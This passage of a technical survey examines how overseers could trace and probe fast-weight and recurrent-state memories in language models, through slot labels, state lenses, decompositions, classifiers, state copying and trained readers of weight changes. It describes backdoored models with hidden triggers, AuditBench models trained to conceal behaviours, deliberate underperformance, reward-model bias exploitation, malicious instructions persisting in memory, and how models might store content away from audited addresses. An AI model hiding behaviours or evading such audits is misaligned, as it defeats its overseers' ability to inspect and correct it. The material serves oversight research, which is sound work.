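A gate g then mixes this result y with the token's own value v, giving g y + (1 - g)v. If g is close to 0, the retrieved slots hardly affect the output, so a useful trace has to include the gate value as well as the slot numbers. On an encyclopedia article about Sakana AI, the gate in the upper memory layer rose mainly at rare names, such as "Llion Jones", while the gate in the lower layer stayed high for almost every token.

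### How a write changes a slot

After each chunk of 512 tokens, the layer takes one gradient step to reduce a reconstruction loss, much as a TTT layer does. The target for token t is the value of the token after it, since the model's task is to predict what comes next:

loss = Σ_t ½ g_t ‖v_(t+1) - y_t‖²

Each slot that the chunk used then changes by

V_i ← V_i + (1/n_i) Σ_t g_t w_(t,i)(v_(t+1) - y_t)

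where n_i is the number of times the chunk used slot i. All other slots keep exactly the values they had.

A single write usually moves the read only part of the way to its target. If the gate is 1 and the eight weights are equal, each slot moves by an eighth of the gap between the read and its target. The read gives each slot a weight of one eighth, so it also moves by 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8 of the gap. Four identical writes would close about 41% of it. This may partly explain why FwPKM models remember a text much better after reading it several times.

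Sparse memories also tend to reuse the same few slots. A second loss counteracts this by adjusting the keys after each chunk. For each key table, it minimises Σ_i p_i log p_i, where p_i is the average weight on key i over the chunk. This sum is lowest when tokens use all the keys equally. When Zhao and Jones trained the keys with the reconstruction loss instead, the share of slots in use over 32,000 tokens of long documents fell from 28.4% to 8.0%.

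Spreading writes across more slots makes labels more informative because fewer passages share each slot. But each key belongs to 512 slots, so adjusting one key changes the addresses of all 512, including those the chunk never wrote to. The labels on these unwritten slots are still correct, but a query that used to reach one of them may now reach a different slot.

### Tracing a six-digit number

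In a case study, Zhao and Jones inserted five ID codes, each with a six-digit number, into about 4,000 tokens of fiction. A model with two FwPKM layers read the text four times and then had to give the number for ID 8320, which was 964876. For each digit, the researchers listed the eight slots that each layer retrieved and labeled each slot with the text that produced its latest write. Because the labels came from a record of the writes, the researchers didn't have to interpret the 512 numbers in each slot.

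About two thirds of the 96 retrieved slots pointed to the right digit in the right passage. The first digit was the hardest, with only seven of 16 slots pointing to it. The others led to the numbers of other IDs or to unrelated phrases, such as one about a bottle of water. From the second digit on, the digit the model had just produced helped narrow the search, and at least ten of the 16 slots were right each time. One retrieved slot had no source because no token had written to it. The model still gave the whole number correctly.

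An operator can therefore trace an answer to a passage by looking up a few labels. However, these slots may not have produced the answer. The passage was 89.66% of the way through the text, or roughly 420 tokens from the end, and the model also has attention layers that cover the most recent 512 tokens, so ordinary attention could have supplied the answer.

There is better evidence that the models use the memory in general. They can find numbers in texts of 128,000 tokens, far beyond the attention window, and freezing the fast weights makes their predictions on long documents noticeably worse. To test the traced slots, an experimenter could reset those that point to the passage, then reset the same number of other slots instead, and compare the model's answers. This would be cleaner than erasing an item from a dense memory, because resetting one slot leaves the others unchanged.

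The four readings also make the labels look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The model updated its memory once per reading, so the last text to write to a slot was probably the same text that had written to it before. The table also had plenty of room, since one reading of 4,000 tokens, at eight slots per token, can touch at most an eighth of it. After a single reading, accuracy was below 10% in many of the tests. The case study traces only a correct answer, though a trace of one of those wrong answers would be at least as useful to an overseer.

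### What a "last written by" label leaves out

A new write adjusts what is already in a slot, so earlier text can still affect the slot's contents after the label has changed. Suppose a query reads only one slot, which holds a single number and starts at 0, and the gate is 0.5, so each write moves the number halfway to its target. Passage A has a target of 10, which moves the number from 0 to 5. Passage B has a target of 2, which moves it from 5 to 3.5. The label now names passage B, but 2.5 of the 3.5 came from passage A.

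Most slots in regular use would have this problem. Zhao and Jones measured how often tokens shared slots over stretches of 32,000 tokens. In long documents, about 85% of slot uses went to slots that the same stretch used more than once, and each slot in use received about 3.5 writes on average. If several of those writes come from one chunk, the layer averages them into one update, so no single token made the last write.

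Listing every token that wrote to the slot would help, but the list can still miss an influence because the correction at each write depends on the average of all eight slots. What passage A left in one slot therefore affects what passage B later writes to the other seven, even if A never wrote to them.

A label also needs to record more than a position in the text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace the actions and memories of AI agents, recommends that each memory entry record details including its source type, time, author, supporting evidence and update history. The survey discusses memories kept as text, but the author matters at least as much in FwPKM, because it uses one set of fast weights for all the sequences in a batch. If a commercial service did the same with its users' conversations, a slot retrieved for one user could contain another user's text.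 A separate memory for each user would avoid this, but each would take up about 540 megabytes per layer.

Labeling every slot with a four-byte text position takes only about one megabyte per layer. Storing the slot numbers and weights for every write would take about 64 megabytes per layer for a million tokens. That is far less than a full write log, but it doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the memory.

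In some slot memories, each token's share of a slot can be calculated exactly. In *Raven* (Afzal, Bick and colleagues, 2026), a slot's new content depends only on its old content and the current token. A write of strength p keeps 1 - p of the old content and adds p of the new, as in the example with passages A and B. A token's share of the slot is therefore its own p multiplied by the 1 - p of every later write. A label could list these shares as percentages, and multiplying them by the weight the model gives each slot would divide a whole read among its source tokens.

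Afzal and colleagues plotted which slots received which tokens, but did not build such labels. In a prompt containing a password, some slots received almost only the password's tokens. But the prompt was only a few sentences long, and Raven has 256 slots per head. If each token writes to 32 of them, the average slot receives 2,000 tokens from a 16,000-token text, so many of the lists of shares would be very long.

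Writing each token to fewer slots would shorten the lists and make the memory easier to trace, but it can also make the memory worse. A Raven model with about 400 million parameters and 256 slots found a number hidden in 8,000 tokens of ordinary prose 81.6% of the time when each token wrote to 128 slots, but only 18.4% of the time when each token wrote to 32. Writing to all 256 slots was also worse than writing to 128, with a success rate of 47.8%.

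### Speed, retrieval and forgetting

The main drawback of FwPKM is its speed. On a single GPU, a plain Gated DeltaNet model of 112 million parameters processed 54.4 training samples per second. With three FwPKM layers it processed 19.0, compared with 46.2 for a model with dense fast-weight networks in the same places. The number of calculations rose by only about 3%, and Zhao and Jones blame the slowdown on immature code for sparse updates. They did not report how fast the models generate text.

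Their explanation is plausible, because a more recent sparse memory runs much faster. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) applies the gated delta rule to a table of slots. At 8 billion parameters, a training step took 16% longer than with Gated DeltaNet, and text generation was 3% slower at 131,000 tokens. Its update rule differs from FwPKM's, so FwPKM might not be able to run as fast. Some slowdown may also be unavoidable, since a large table doesn't fit in the small, fast memory on the GPU chip.

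FwPKM improves retrieval from long texts. In models without full attention, accuracy on the hidden-number test often rose from below 10% after one reading to above 50% after two, and further readings brought it above 70%. The models were trained only on 4,000-token texts, yet retrieval also worked at 128,000 tokens. But every extra reading means processing the whole text again, and the benefit depends on the rest of the model, since models with full attention make little use of FwPKM.

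The memory is much worse at keeping what it has learned. Zhao and Jones had models read 4 million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including mathematics, law and patents, while only the fast weights changed. Predictions improved in the field a model had just read, but the gains often disappeared once it moved on. This is to be expected, because each token writes to eight slots, so 4 million tokens amount to about 122 writes per slot. After the patents, a "last written by" label would point to a patent for most of the slots in use, regardless of how much they retained from earlier fields.

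FwPKM has no gate that makes unused slots fade, so an instruction from a malicious web page could stay at full strength until a query reaches it. Labels would let an overseer list every slot that the page was the last to change, even if the model hadn't read from those slots since.

### Whether other slot memories allow the same tracing

*Sparse Delta Memory*, from Meta, would allow more precise tracing than a "last written by" label. Each token writes to 64 slots per head and reads from 64, and an earlier write directly affects a read only if they share a slot. To speed up training, the code already calculates the strength of this overlap for every pair of tokens within a chunk. An operator who extended the calculation to the whole text could work out how much each earlier write contributed to a read, as with a write log, but most of the contributions would be zero.

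The training code also reverses writes one at a time to recover earlier states of the memory. Cabannes and colleagues report that, for sequences of 16,384 tokens, this reduces the saved states for one layer from 226 to 8 gigabytes. Undoing recent writes is therefore practical, at least in training. Saving the whole memory is less practical, because the slots of the 8-billion-parameter model hold almost 8 billion numbers, which take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

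The model starts each text with slot contents that it learned in training. These have no source in the input, so a label could mark them only as "from training". At 1.4 billion parameters, they raised the average score on a set of long-text retrieval tasks from 28.0% to 31.4%. The memory is large, but it retrieves far more than a dense one. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% on the same tasks, compared with 34.3% for Gated DeltaNet and 61.3% for full attention.

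Other designs would make the labels coarser or reduce the number of writes. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) sends each token to whole sections of the memory, so a label could only narrow a source down to the text that had used that section. *Write What Matters* (2026) separates the decision about whether a token should write at all from the later choice of slot. If fewer tokens write, each slot has fewer possible sources.

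Slot labels could also work for slow weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, teach a model new facts by training only a few slots in a table of one million. They choose slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. A slot's score is its share of all slot uses in the current batch, multiplied by

log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

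where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that helps with grammar everywhere gets a low score and stays unchanged. Performance on a separate set of questions fell by 11% after this training, compared with 89% after training all the weights and 71% with a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank weight change added to a fixed model.

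Lin and colleagues do not label the slots with sources, but a developer easily could, because each training step changes a known set of slots. They found that different wordings of a fact and the question about it typically had 100 to 500 slots in common, and in two of their three published examples, training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer the question. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds tables of memory slots to models that have already been trained, so developers could try this without building a new model.

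The labels would work less well the more the model had to learn. In the experiment with 1,000 single facts, each step trained at most 500 slots, so the average slot would change at most once. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 passages and trained 10,000 slots for each. The average slot would then change about 18 times, and a label naming only the last passage would leave out most of the sources.

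## Probing the memory matrix from outside

An operator has to set up write logs and slot labels before the text arrives. An overseer who has neither can still save a copy of the memory at some point in the text and examine the numbers directly. The copy is small. *Tandem* (2026) puts the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B, meaning the fixed-size memory in its 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, at 50.25 mebibytes per sequence, however long the prompt. In a model with only such layers, the copy also contains everything that matters. As *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes in the course of a proof, the state alone determines how the model will respond to any given continuation. (Qwen3.5-4B has eight attention layers as well, so an overseer would need their cache too.)

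There are four main ways to examine a saved state:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a positive result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query it with chosen keys | The matrix and the keys of some words | A vector for each key, decoded into likely words | The memory returns related content at that address |
| Split it into its strongest directions | The matrix | Pairs of address and content vectors, ranked by strength | Most of the matrix's strength lies in those directions |
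| Train a classifier | Many states with known labels | A predicted label for a new state | The state contains information that separates the labels |
| Copy it into another run | States from two runs | A change in the second run's behaviour | The copied numbers affect that behaviour |

Only copying tests whether the model uses what is in the state. The other methods can find a fact that has no effect on what the model does.

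### Querying the memory with chosen words

To query a memory S with a key k, the overseer computes S k. A delta-rule layer does a similar multiplication before each write, so an overseer watching a live run can record the results.

A word has many keys, because each head in each layer computes its own from the token's vector at that depth, and that vector depends on the surrounding text. To look up "Paris", the overseer has to run sentences containing the word through the model, record the keys each head computes, and query that head's matrix with them.

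The details depend on the design. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder et al., 2026) shows this by writing four delta-rule memories in a common notation. Kimi Delta Attention, the memory layer in Kimi Linear models, fades each coordinate of the key at its own rate, so part of an address can fade while the rest stays strong. Gated DeltaNet-2 scales down some coordinates of the value before storing it, so the returned vector can differ from the word's value even if no other write has interfered.

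The overseer must also turn the returned vector into words. A simple method, the logit lens, applies the model's final vocabulary scoring to a vector from an earlier layer, but this leaves out the changes later layers would make. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, use a Jacobian lens instead. They ran models on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and measured how a small change in each number of the state would change the last layer. Multiplying a state by the average of these measurements gives a vector in the last layer's coordinates, which the model's vocabulary scoring turns into a ranked list of words.

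This lens doesn't require choosing keys, because the average already reflects the queries the model computed on those passages. It shows roughly what the memory would contribute in ordinary text but may miss content stored at unusual addresses.

Wang and Reid tested the lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For one prompt, the model had to identify what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, the state lens at one layer ranked "Seattle" first in the whole vocabulary from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the city's name does not appear in the prompt.

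The Mamba-2 states scored 0.557 on multi-step questions, 0.795 on arithmetic and only 0.101 on poetry, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean the right concept ranked higher. A similar lens on the model's residual stream, the vector that each layer passes to the next, scored 0.475 on multi-step questions and 0.460 on arithmetic.

These scores make the method look more practical than it is. A concept counted as found if it ranked high in any of 63 layers, and the researchers knew which concept to look for. An overseer who didn't know would have to read 63 lists of words. The lens can also miss information that the model evidently has. When asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald, the model correctly answered 5, but "May" never entered the state lens's top 100.

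In another test, the model read a list of 80 words. Over the last quarter of the list, an average of only 6.7 earlier words appeared among the lens's top five in at least one layer. With lenses for 23 layers instead of 63, the average was 3.1, so an overseer who examines only some of the layers could badly underestimate what the memory holds.

### Splitting the matrix into its strongest directions

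An overseer with no particular word in mind can use the singular value decomposition, which rewrites the memory matrix as a sum of products of two vectors and ranks the products by strength. Each product resembles a write, with an address vector and a content vector. If a few products account for nearly all of the matrix, the overseer has much less to read.

The products that the decomposition returns need not be the ones the model wrote. In the two-write example, the decomposition of (3.8, -1.6) is a single product of strength 4.12 at address (0.92, -0.39), which matches neither of the model's real keys. The decomposition always returns addresses at right angles to each other, but real keys overlap.

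*SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) measures how many directions a memory needs in a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and 192 heads, each with a 256 × 256 matrix. The measure, called effective rank, is the number of directions needed to hold 95% of the sum of squared strengths. It was usually far below 256, but it varied widely between heads and between ordinary text and a retrieval task. An overseer who inspects the same number of directions in every head would therefore waste effort on some heads and miss content in others.

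Wan and colleagues wanted to shrink the memory, and their results show how much this mistake can reduce accuracy. They cut the memory to a quarter of its size by keeping only some key directions. When they kept the same number of directions in every head, accuracy on four-choice retrieval questions fell from 70.5% to 46.1% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy fell only to 60.4% when they kept more directions in the heads that needed them.

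Directions chosen from the keys also preserved retrieval better than directions chosen from the states themselves, so the strongest parts of a state are evidently not always the most useful. A single malicious instruction among thousands of writes could easily lie in the 5% that the effective rank leaves out.

The strongest direction may contain little about the text. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) proves that the states of Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Mamba-2 split exactly into a content part and a "sink". After the head normalises its output, the sink acts as a fixed offset and a change of scale. An overseer should therefore subtract the sink before interpreting the strongest directions.

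Rank can at least suggest which heads to examine. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the 128 × 128 matrices of Qwen3-Next with a looser measure of rank, which counts every direction stronger than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one. This rank stayed near zero in some heads and climbed close to 128 in others. The same heads stayed low or climbed high throughout a text and across prose, code and mathematics.

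In the instruction-following version of the model, removing the high-rank heads reduced accuracy at finding a planted sentence from 93.8% to 90.6%, while removing the low-rank heads reduced it to 46.9%. But the scores are all consistent with a test of only 32 questions, and in the reasoning version, removing the high-rank heads also lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 62.5%. Still, low-rank heads seem a sensible place to start, since they matter a great deal and have few directions to read. Because the ranks are normally stable, a sudden change might also serve as an alarm that needs little compute. For example, text that repeated in a loop made the ranks shrink and oscillate.

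### Learning a dictionary of writes

A developer can also train a network to find parts of the matrix that look more like real writes. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary and describes each state as a sum of a few of its entries. Each entry, like a write, is a product of two vectors. In one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, 316 of 2,048 entries were in use on held-out text. One was active at punctuation next to list numbers, and another on fragments of newly introduced names.

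To test whether the entries behave like writes, Young removed one of the model's writes, put the best-matching entry in its place and let the model continue. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, the result was closer to the original output than if he had only deleted the write. Doing better than deletion is a weak standard, but a random product of two vectors usually did worse.

Young also predicted how much an entry would raise or lower a word's score. The prediction is the product of three factors: how much of the entry remains after the later gates, how well its address matches the current query, and how well its content matches the word's vector in the output vocabulary. For eight entries in the small model, the predictions explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects.

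The method did not scale up well. In a head of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the entries beat deletion only 48% of the time, and the formula's predictions were worse than always guessing the average effect. Yet this dictionary reconstructed the states more accurately than the smaller model's. The replacement test worked on Mamba-2 (88.1%) but not on RWKV-7, another recurrent model (45.3%). Fewer than 1% of the entries reappeared when Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start, so any hand-made labels would have to be redone.

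### Training a classifier on the state

A classifier is useful when the overseer has a specific question, such as which of 20 professions the text gave for a certain person. The overseer collects memory states from many texts where the answer is known, trains a simple classifier to predict the answer from the numbers in each state, and tests it on new texts.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, did this with two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt first named a person and then listed many people with their professions. In one version, the word "target" marked the right entry. The classifiers predicted the profession better, and from earlier layers, when the mark was present. In the matching task with phone numbers, the models' own answers were also much better with the mark. This suggests that without the mark, the models often failed to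 store the entry properly, rather than failing to retrieve it.

So far this is only a correlation. To test whether the gates cause the difference in accuracy, Yarden and colleagues copied the gates for the phone number's ten digits from the marked prompt to the unmarked one. These gates control how strongly the model writes each digit to memory. Copying them raised accuracy on the unmarked prompt nearly to the level of the marked prompt, and copying in the other direction lowered accuracy on the marked prompt to the unmarked level.

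A successful classifier doesn't show that the model can extract the same information. Recognising something can take far less memory than using it, as in the function-learning experiment of Pari and colleagues, so a classifier may succeed on a trace too faint for the model to use in its task. Because each state contains many thousands of numbers, the classifier can also pick up accidental patterns, so the overseer should check that it fails when the training labels are shuffled.

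A classifier's failure also proves little. *Lost in State Space* (2026) trained a classifier to judge from the raw state of a small Mamba model whether sentences were grammatical. After ten rounds of training, it put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class, although 322 belonged in the other. The state may have lacked the information, or may have held it in a form this classifier couldn't learn to use.

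### Testing whether the model uses what is there

A crude check is to set the state to zero and see how much a layer's output changes. *Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) did this for Mamba blocks in small adapters. The relative change was 0.13 at the first token and about 0.6 later in the prompt. The blocks were clearly using their state, but the test doesn't show which content they used.

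Copying a state is more specific. The experimenter writes two prompts of the same length that differ in one fact, runs both, and copies part of the first run's state into the second. If the second run gives the first run's answer, the copied part contained something that determines the answer. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) redirected 99% of answers in a hybrid model by copying one memory block's output. Copying the block's state also redirected answers. Such a result holds for that pair of prompts and that part of the model. It does not explain how the model computes the answer, a limit that *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses for copying experiments in general.

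Checking a decoded or compressed state by how closely its numbers match the original can mislead. In *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), which moves states between models of different sizes, a smaller numerical error did not always produce a better continuation. Young's dictionary for the larger Qwen model had the same problem.

The clearest evidence that a model may not use the readable content in its state comes from editing that state. Wang and Reid used the directions their lens had identified for pairs of concepts, such as Brazil and Mexico, to change the state from the first concept to the second. If the model was using the concept to answer a question about the country's language, the answer should have changed from Portuguese to Spanish. Mamba-2's states were very readable, but the edit produced the intended answer to only 1 of 90 such questions. In Mamba-3 it worked for 19 of 90, compared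 with 1 of 90 for edits in other directions.

A stronger edit, applied to the residual stream as well as the state, put the new concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. But when the question required a further step, the models often output the concept itself instead of the answer. For example, after an edit from Einstein to Newton, a question about the scientist's first name should produce "Isaac", not "Newton".

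The state may still play a part in the answers despite these failures. Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit, so there wasn't much reasoning to redirect. The lens also finds directions that affect which words come out, and the model may use different directions when it reasons about a concept. An overseer who finds a suspicious phrase in a state should treat it as a reason to run a copying experiment, and should not dismiss the phrase just because one edit had no effect.

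### When the memory does not store pairs

Querying a memory with a word's key assumes that the model stored the word's value at that key and later reads from that key. Liu and colleagues have evidence against both assumptions in test-time training. When they retrained a language model with the gradient reversed, its perplexity was 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the original. Reading the memory with keys instead of queries gave 16.18. Results on two image tasks also barely changed.

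They also let trained models take extra gradient steps for each write. The memories then reproduced the values more accurately, but the models' performance got worse. In a model that renders a scene from new angles, a two-dimensional plot showed queries and keys in separate clusters. The model therefore seems to read from addresses unlike those it writes to, though such plots can exaggerate gaps.

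Algebra helps explain the reversed gradient. Suppose the memory is a single matrix S, and training rewards a large dot product between S k and v. An ordinary step adds η v k^T to S, and a reversed step subtracts it. If the slow weights that compute v learn to compute -v instead, the two models are identical.

The same argument fails for the delta rule. Reversing its gradient gives

S_t = S_(t-1)(I + b k k^T) - b v k^T

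The first term now amplifies the old content at k instead of erasing it. Changing the sign of v can't undo that, so the result may not hold for Gated DeltaNet.

For memories with several layers, Liu and colleagues explain the results with the dual form, in which the memory is a learned kind of linear attention. The hidden layers φ produce the effective keys and queries, and the effective values are the corrections, not v. Because φ changes with each write, the same vector can produce an effective key and an effective query that differ, so the model can still work when keys replace queries. On this view, the purpose of the inner loop is to learn how to mix information from earlier tokens rather than to store key-value pairs accurately.

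A probe that expects pairs could then give badly wrong results. In the single-matrix case with a reversed gradient, it would return something close to -v, and its user might conclude that the memory held the opposite of the text. If the model's queries lie far from its keys, a probe that uses keys also reads addresses that the model seldom uses. It is safer to use queries recorded while the model runs and to decode the results through its later layers, which is roughly what Wang and Reid's lens does. Classifiers and copying experiments don't assume that the memory stores pairs.

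The linear form lets the overseer analyse a weighted sum instead of a long optimisation process. If the model writes only to the last layer, the hidden layers' feature map φ is fixed and the whole changing memory is a single matrix. The overseer can split this matrix into directions and compare its states at different points in the text. If the hidden layers change too, each write changes the effective query that φ produces from the same input query, so the overseer has to recompute the effective queries for every saved state.

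NVIDIA's summary of the work distinguishes two kinds of test-time training, and the equivalence with linear attention applies to only one of them. The other kind trains the inner loop directly on the final task, such as predicting the next token, and has no key-value loss. Liu and colleagues expect their result to extend to *Titans* but have not tested it there.

### What easier probing would cost

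The best-measured design choice is a linear memory. Liu and colleagues simplified their language model's memory one step at a time until it was plain linear attention:

| Change, added to those above it | Perplexity | Memory layer speed, million tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43 | 4.3 |
| Write only to the last layer | 15.93 | 10.6 |
| Stop rescaling the weights after each write | 16.31 | 30.2 |
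| Replace the network with one matrix | 16.23 | 49.7 |
| Drop the separate step size for each token | 16.12 | 54.0 |
| Drop the carry-over of earlier gradients | 15.97 | 57.3 |
| Drop gradient orthogonalisation | 16.80 | 124.6 |

Replacing the network with one matrix made predictions slightly better. The only change that made them much worse was dropping orthogonalisation, which adjusts each update so that its directions have about equal strength. A developer could keep that step and still have a linear memory, with a perplexity of 15.97, though an orthogonalised update can no longer be separated cleanly into contributions from each token. These results may not hold for other tasks and designs. On the scene-rendering task, replacing the network with one matrix lowered image quality from 25.93 to 25.71 decibels. Liu and colleagues' result is also hard to square with that of Loo and colleagues,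 whose network memory predicted text better than Gated DeltaNet.

If keys were nearly orthogonal, writes would interfere less with each other and queries would return much cleaner results. A developer could penalise overlap during training but could not remove it entirely, because a text has far more tokens than a key has dimensions. Overlap may also be useful if it lets the model treat related words alike. None of the studies above trained a model with such a penalty, so they don't show how it would affect the model's performance.

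Using fewer heads would leave fewer matrices to examine, but not necessarily less content to read. A layer with 32 heads of 128 × 128 numbers has the same capacity as a single 724 × 724 matrix, in which more of the content would overlap. The nearest measurement comes from removing heads after training. Without its high-rank heads, the instruction-following Qwen3-Next scored 68.8% on a mathematics test, down from 75.0%. A model trained with fewer heads from the start might do better, but Sun and colleagues did not train one. Mamba-2 offers a partial alternative. The formulas in *StateX* (2025) show that all heads in a Mamba-2 layer share the same keys and queries, so one query can probe every head.

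The option that takes the least compute is for an overseer to run a fixed set of audit queries on a saved copy of every memory. Reading the copy doesn't change the original, so the task score stays the same. In a model with 30 memory layers of 32 heads each, a thousand queries per head would take about 16 billion multiplications, roughly what a model with 3 billion active weights needs to process five tokens. Decoding the results into words would take longer.

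Fixed queries would also let overseers compare one memory with thousands of others and notice unusual answers, but they reveal only what is stored near the addresses they probe. Developers could train the model to return clear answers to these queries. This would use some of the memory's capacity, and none of these studies measured how much. Such training might also teach the model to store other content away from the audited addresses, so developers would need to keep some queries out of training and use them only for testing.

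## Trained readers that describe weight changes in words

A trained reader is a language model, or an adapter attached to one, that has learned from many examples to describe in sentences what a weight change contains. Probes instead return vectors, labels or ranked lists of words, which an overseer still has to interpret. Researchers have built trained readers for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrow set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights over many steps, whereas a fast-weight memory fills up in a single pass through a text, so a reader that works on one may not work on the other.

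### The shared recipe

Weight changes don't come with correct descriptions, so researchers train the reader on changes they make themselves, whose content they already know. They choose a fact or habit, fine-tune a copy of the model until it learns it, and save the difference between the new and old weights. After doing this a few thousand times, they add each change to the model in turn, ask a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and train the reader to give the known answer.

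Write W for the model's original weights, Δ_i for the i-th change, q_i for the question, y_i for the correct answer and R for the weights that the reader adds. Training adjusts only R, to minimise

loss(R) = -(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | q_i; W + Δ_i + R)

where n is the number of examples and p is the probability that the combined model gives to the correct answer. R can be a small LoRA adapter or a change to every weight in the model. The same R has to work for all the changes, which pushes it toward a general skill of describing them.

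The model runs with Δ_i applied, and R steers it toward describing the change, so the reader never receives Δ_i as a list of numbers. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for recovering skill documents (written instructions for a class of tasks) from LoRA adapters that encoded them. A network trained to translate the adapter's numbers into text conveyed about one bit of information per 1,000-token document, while a reader that ran the adapter conveyed thousands of bits. The paper's explanation is that a weight change affects the output only through its products with the vectors flowing through the model, so a network given only the numbers must learn to imitate the whole model.

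Different numbers can also represent the same weight change. A LoRA adapter stores its change as the product of two thin matrices, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't alter it. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by converting every adapter to a standard form. A network can then predict an adapter's attributes and performance from the numbers alone. Reading the weights without running them therefore seems good enough for sorting adapters, but not yet for describing them.

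### Hidden topics and hidden triggers

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version of the recipe Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 rank-1 LoRA adapters, the smallest possible. Each made the model enthusiastic about one topic, such as the NBA or the Roman Senate, but only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. They trained the reader, a rank-16 adapter, on 4,660 of these changes and kept the other 100, whose topics were not in the training set, for testing.

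A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how close it came to the true topic. The readers averaged 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B. Without a reader, the fine-tuned models scored 1.21 and 1.12 on the same question. Behavioural testing without the code did little better. Guessing the topic from a Qwen model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The reader also worked when the trigger was an invisible character (4.66), and on LoRA adapters of higher rank than any in its training.

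The topic reader worked only on topic changes. Goel and colleagues trained another reader to recover the headlines behind 100 invented news stories, and it scored 4.22 and 4.56 on the two models. When they gave the topic reader a weight change from a news story, it scored 1.25 and 1.08, about as badly as having no reader. The news reader did equally badly on topics.

Goel and colleagues also trained a reader to state the three-digit code instead of the topic. It was right in 0 of 100 cases on each of five models, and random guessing would be right about once in 1,000. They speculate that the fine-tuned model works like a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy. Someone who inspects the program can see what happens when the password is right, but can't easily work out the password. An overseer with such a reader might learn what a model is hiding without learning what input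 would reveal it.

### A broader reader and its false reports

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the skill more general. They used larger models, mainly one with 70 billion parameters, and made 682 fine-tuned versions in eight categories, including rare quirks, harmful role-play and deliberate failure at mathematics. They also added a training stage that teaches the reader to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

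The main test of the introspection adapter was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting one country's interests, and are trained not to confess them. An investigating agent talks to each model, uses one extra tool and submits ten guesses. With the adapter as the tool, one of the guesses was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent could also learn from ordinary conversation, so the 59% doesn't measure the reader's own accuracy. In a separate experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, readers named the AuditBench behaviour in at most about 10% of their answers.

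The share of correct reports on new behaviours of the types in the training set rose from 37.7% to 77.3% as the model grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while models without the adapter stayed below 10%. Training on seven categories instead of one raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4%, but on AuditBench the gains stopped after five categories.

The reader was again weak at identifying triggers and underlying causes. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. Five-item summaries of the reader's reports included obedience to harmful requests 57.8% of the time, but the reports didn't mention the cipher. Another model had learned to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The reader revealed 16 of that model's 52 biased behaviours, compared with two without the reader, but never revealed the aim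 that connected them.

False reports are the more serious problem for an overseer. When tested on the original model, which had no implanted behaviour, the reader often described behaviours from its own training set. In another test, it reported underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that deliberately underperform, and in 15.8% of its answers about similar models with other faults. If these rates held and one model in 100 deliberately underperformed, only about 2% of reports of underperformance would be true.

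The choice of training examples also affects the reader's errors. Adding a category of harmless role-play to the training data lowered the rate of correct reports on the misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, presumably because training biased the reader toward harmless answers. A developer who trains a reader on mostly harmless memories might see the same effect.

### Questions that give no hint

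Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) set a harder test in *Imprint Reader*. Their reader is a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, trained on weight changes that each carry one of 8,592 facts or one of 8,592 behaviours. They kept a fact only if the model couldn't answer questions about it before fine-tuning and could afterwards, so if the reader misses a fact, the reason can't be that fine-tuning failed to teach it.

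The questions contain no information about the content of the change. A typical one asks the reader to summarise the knowledge change it has just undergone. A quarter of the training examples were controls that teach the reader to abstain. In these, the change was empty or random, and the correct answer was that it contained nothing.

On new weight changes, the reader produced at least one correct description in 100 tries for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. Even these figures overstate how useful the reader would be, because an overseer wouldn't know which of the 100 descriptions were correct.

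The reader did extract some information, however. Chen and colleagues compared the probability it gave to the correct description when it ran the right weight change and when it ran another change of the same type. The right change raised the log probability by 0.1255 nats (0.18 bits) per token. Over a 30-token sentence, that adds up to about five bits, enough to pick one candidate out of roughly 40 but far too little to write down an unknown fact.

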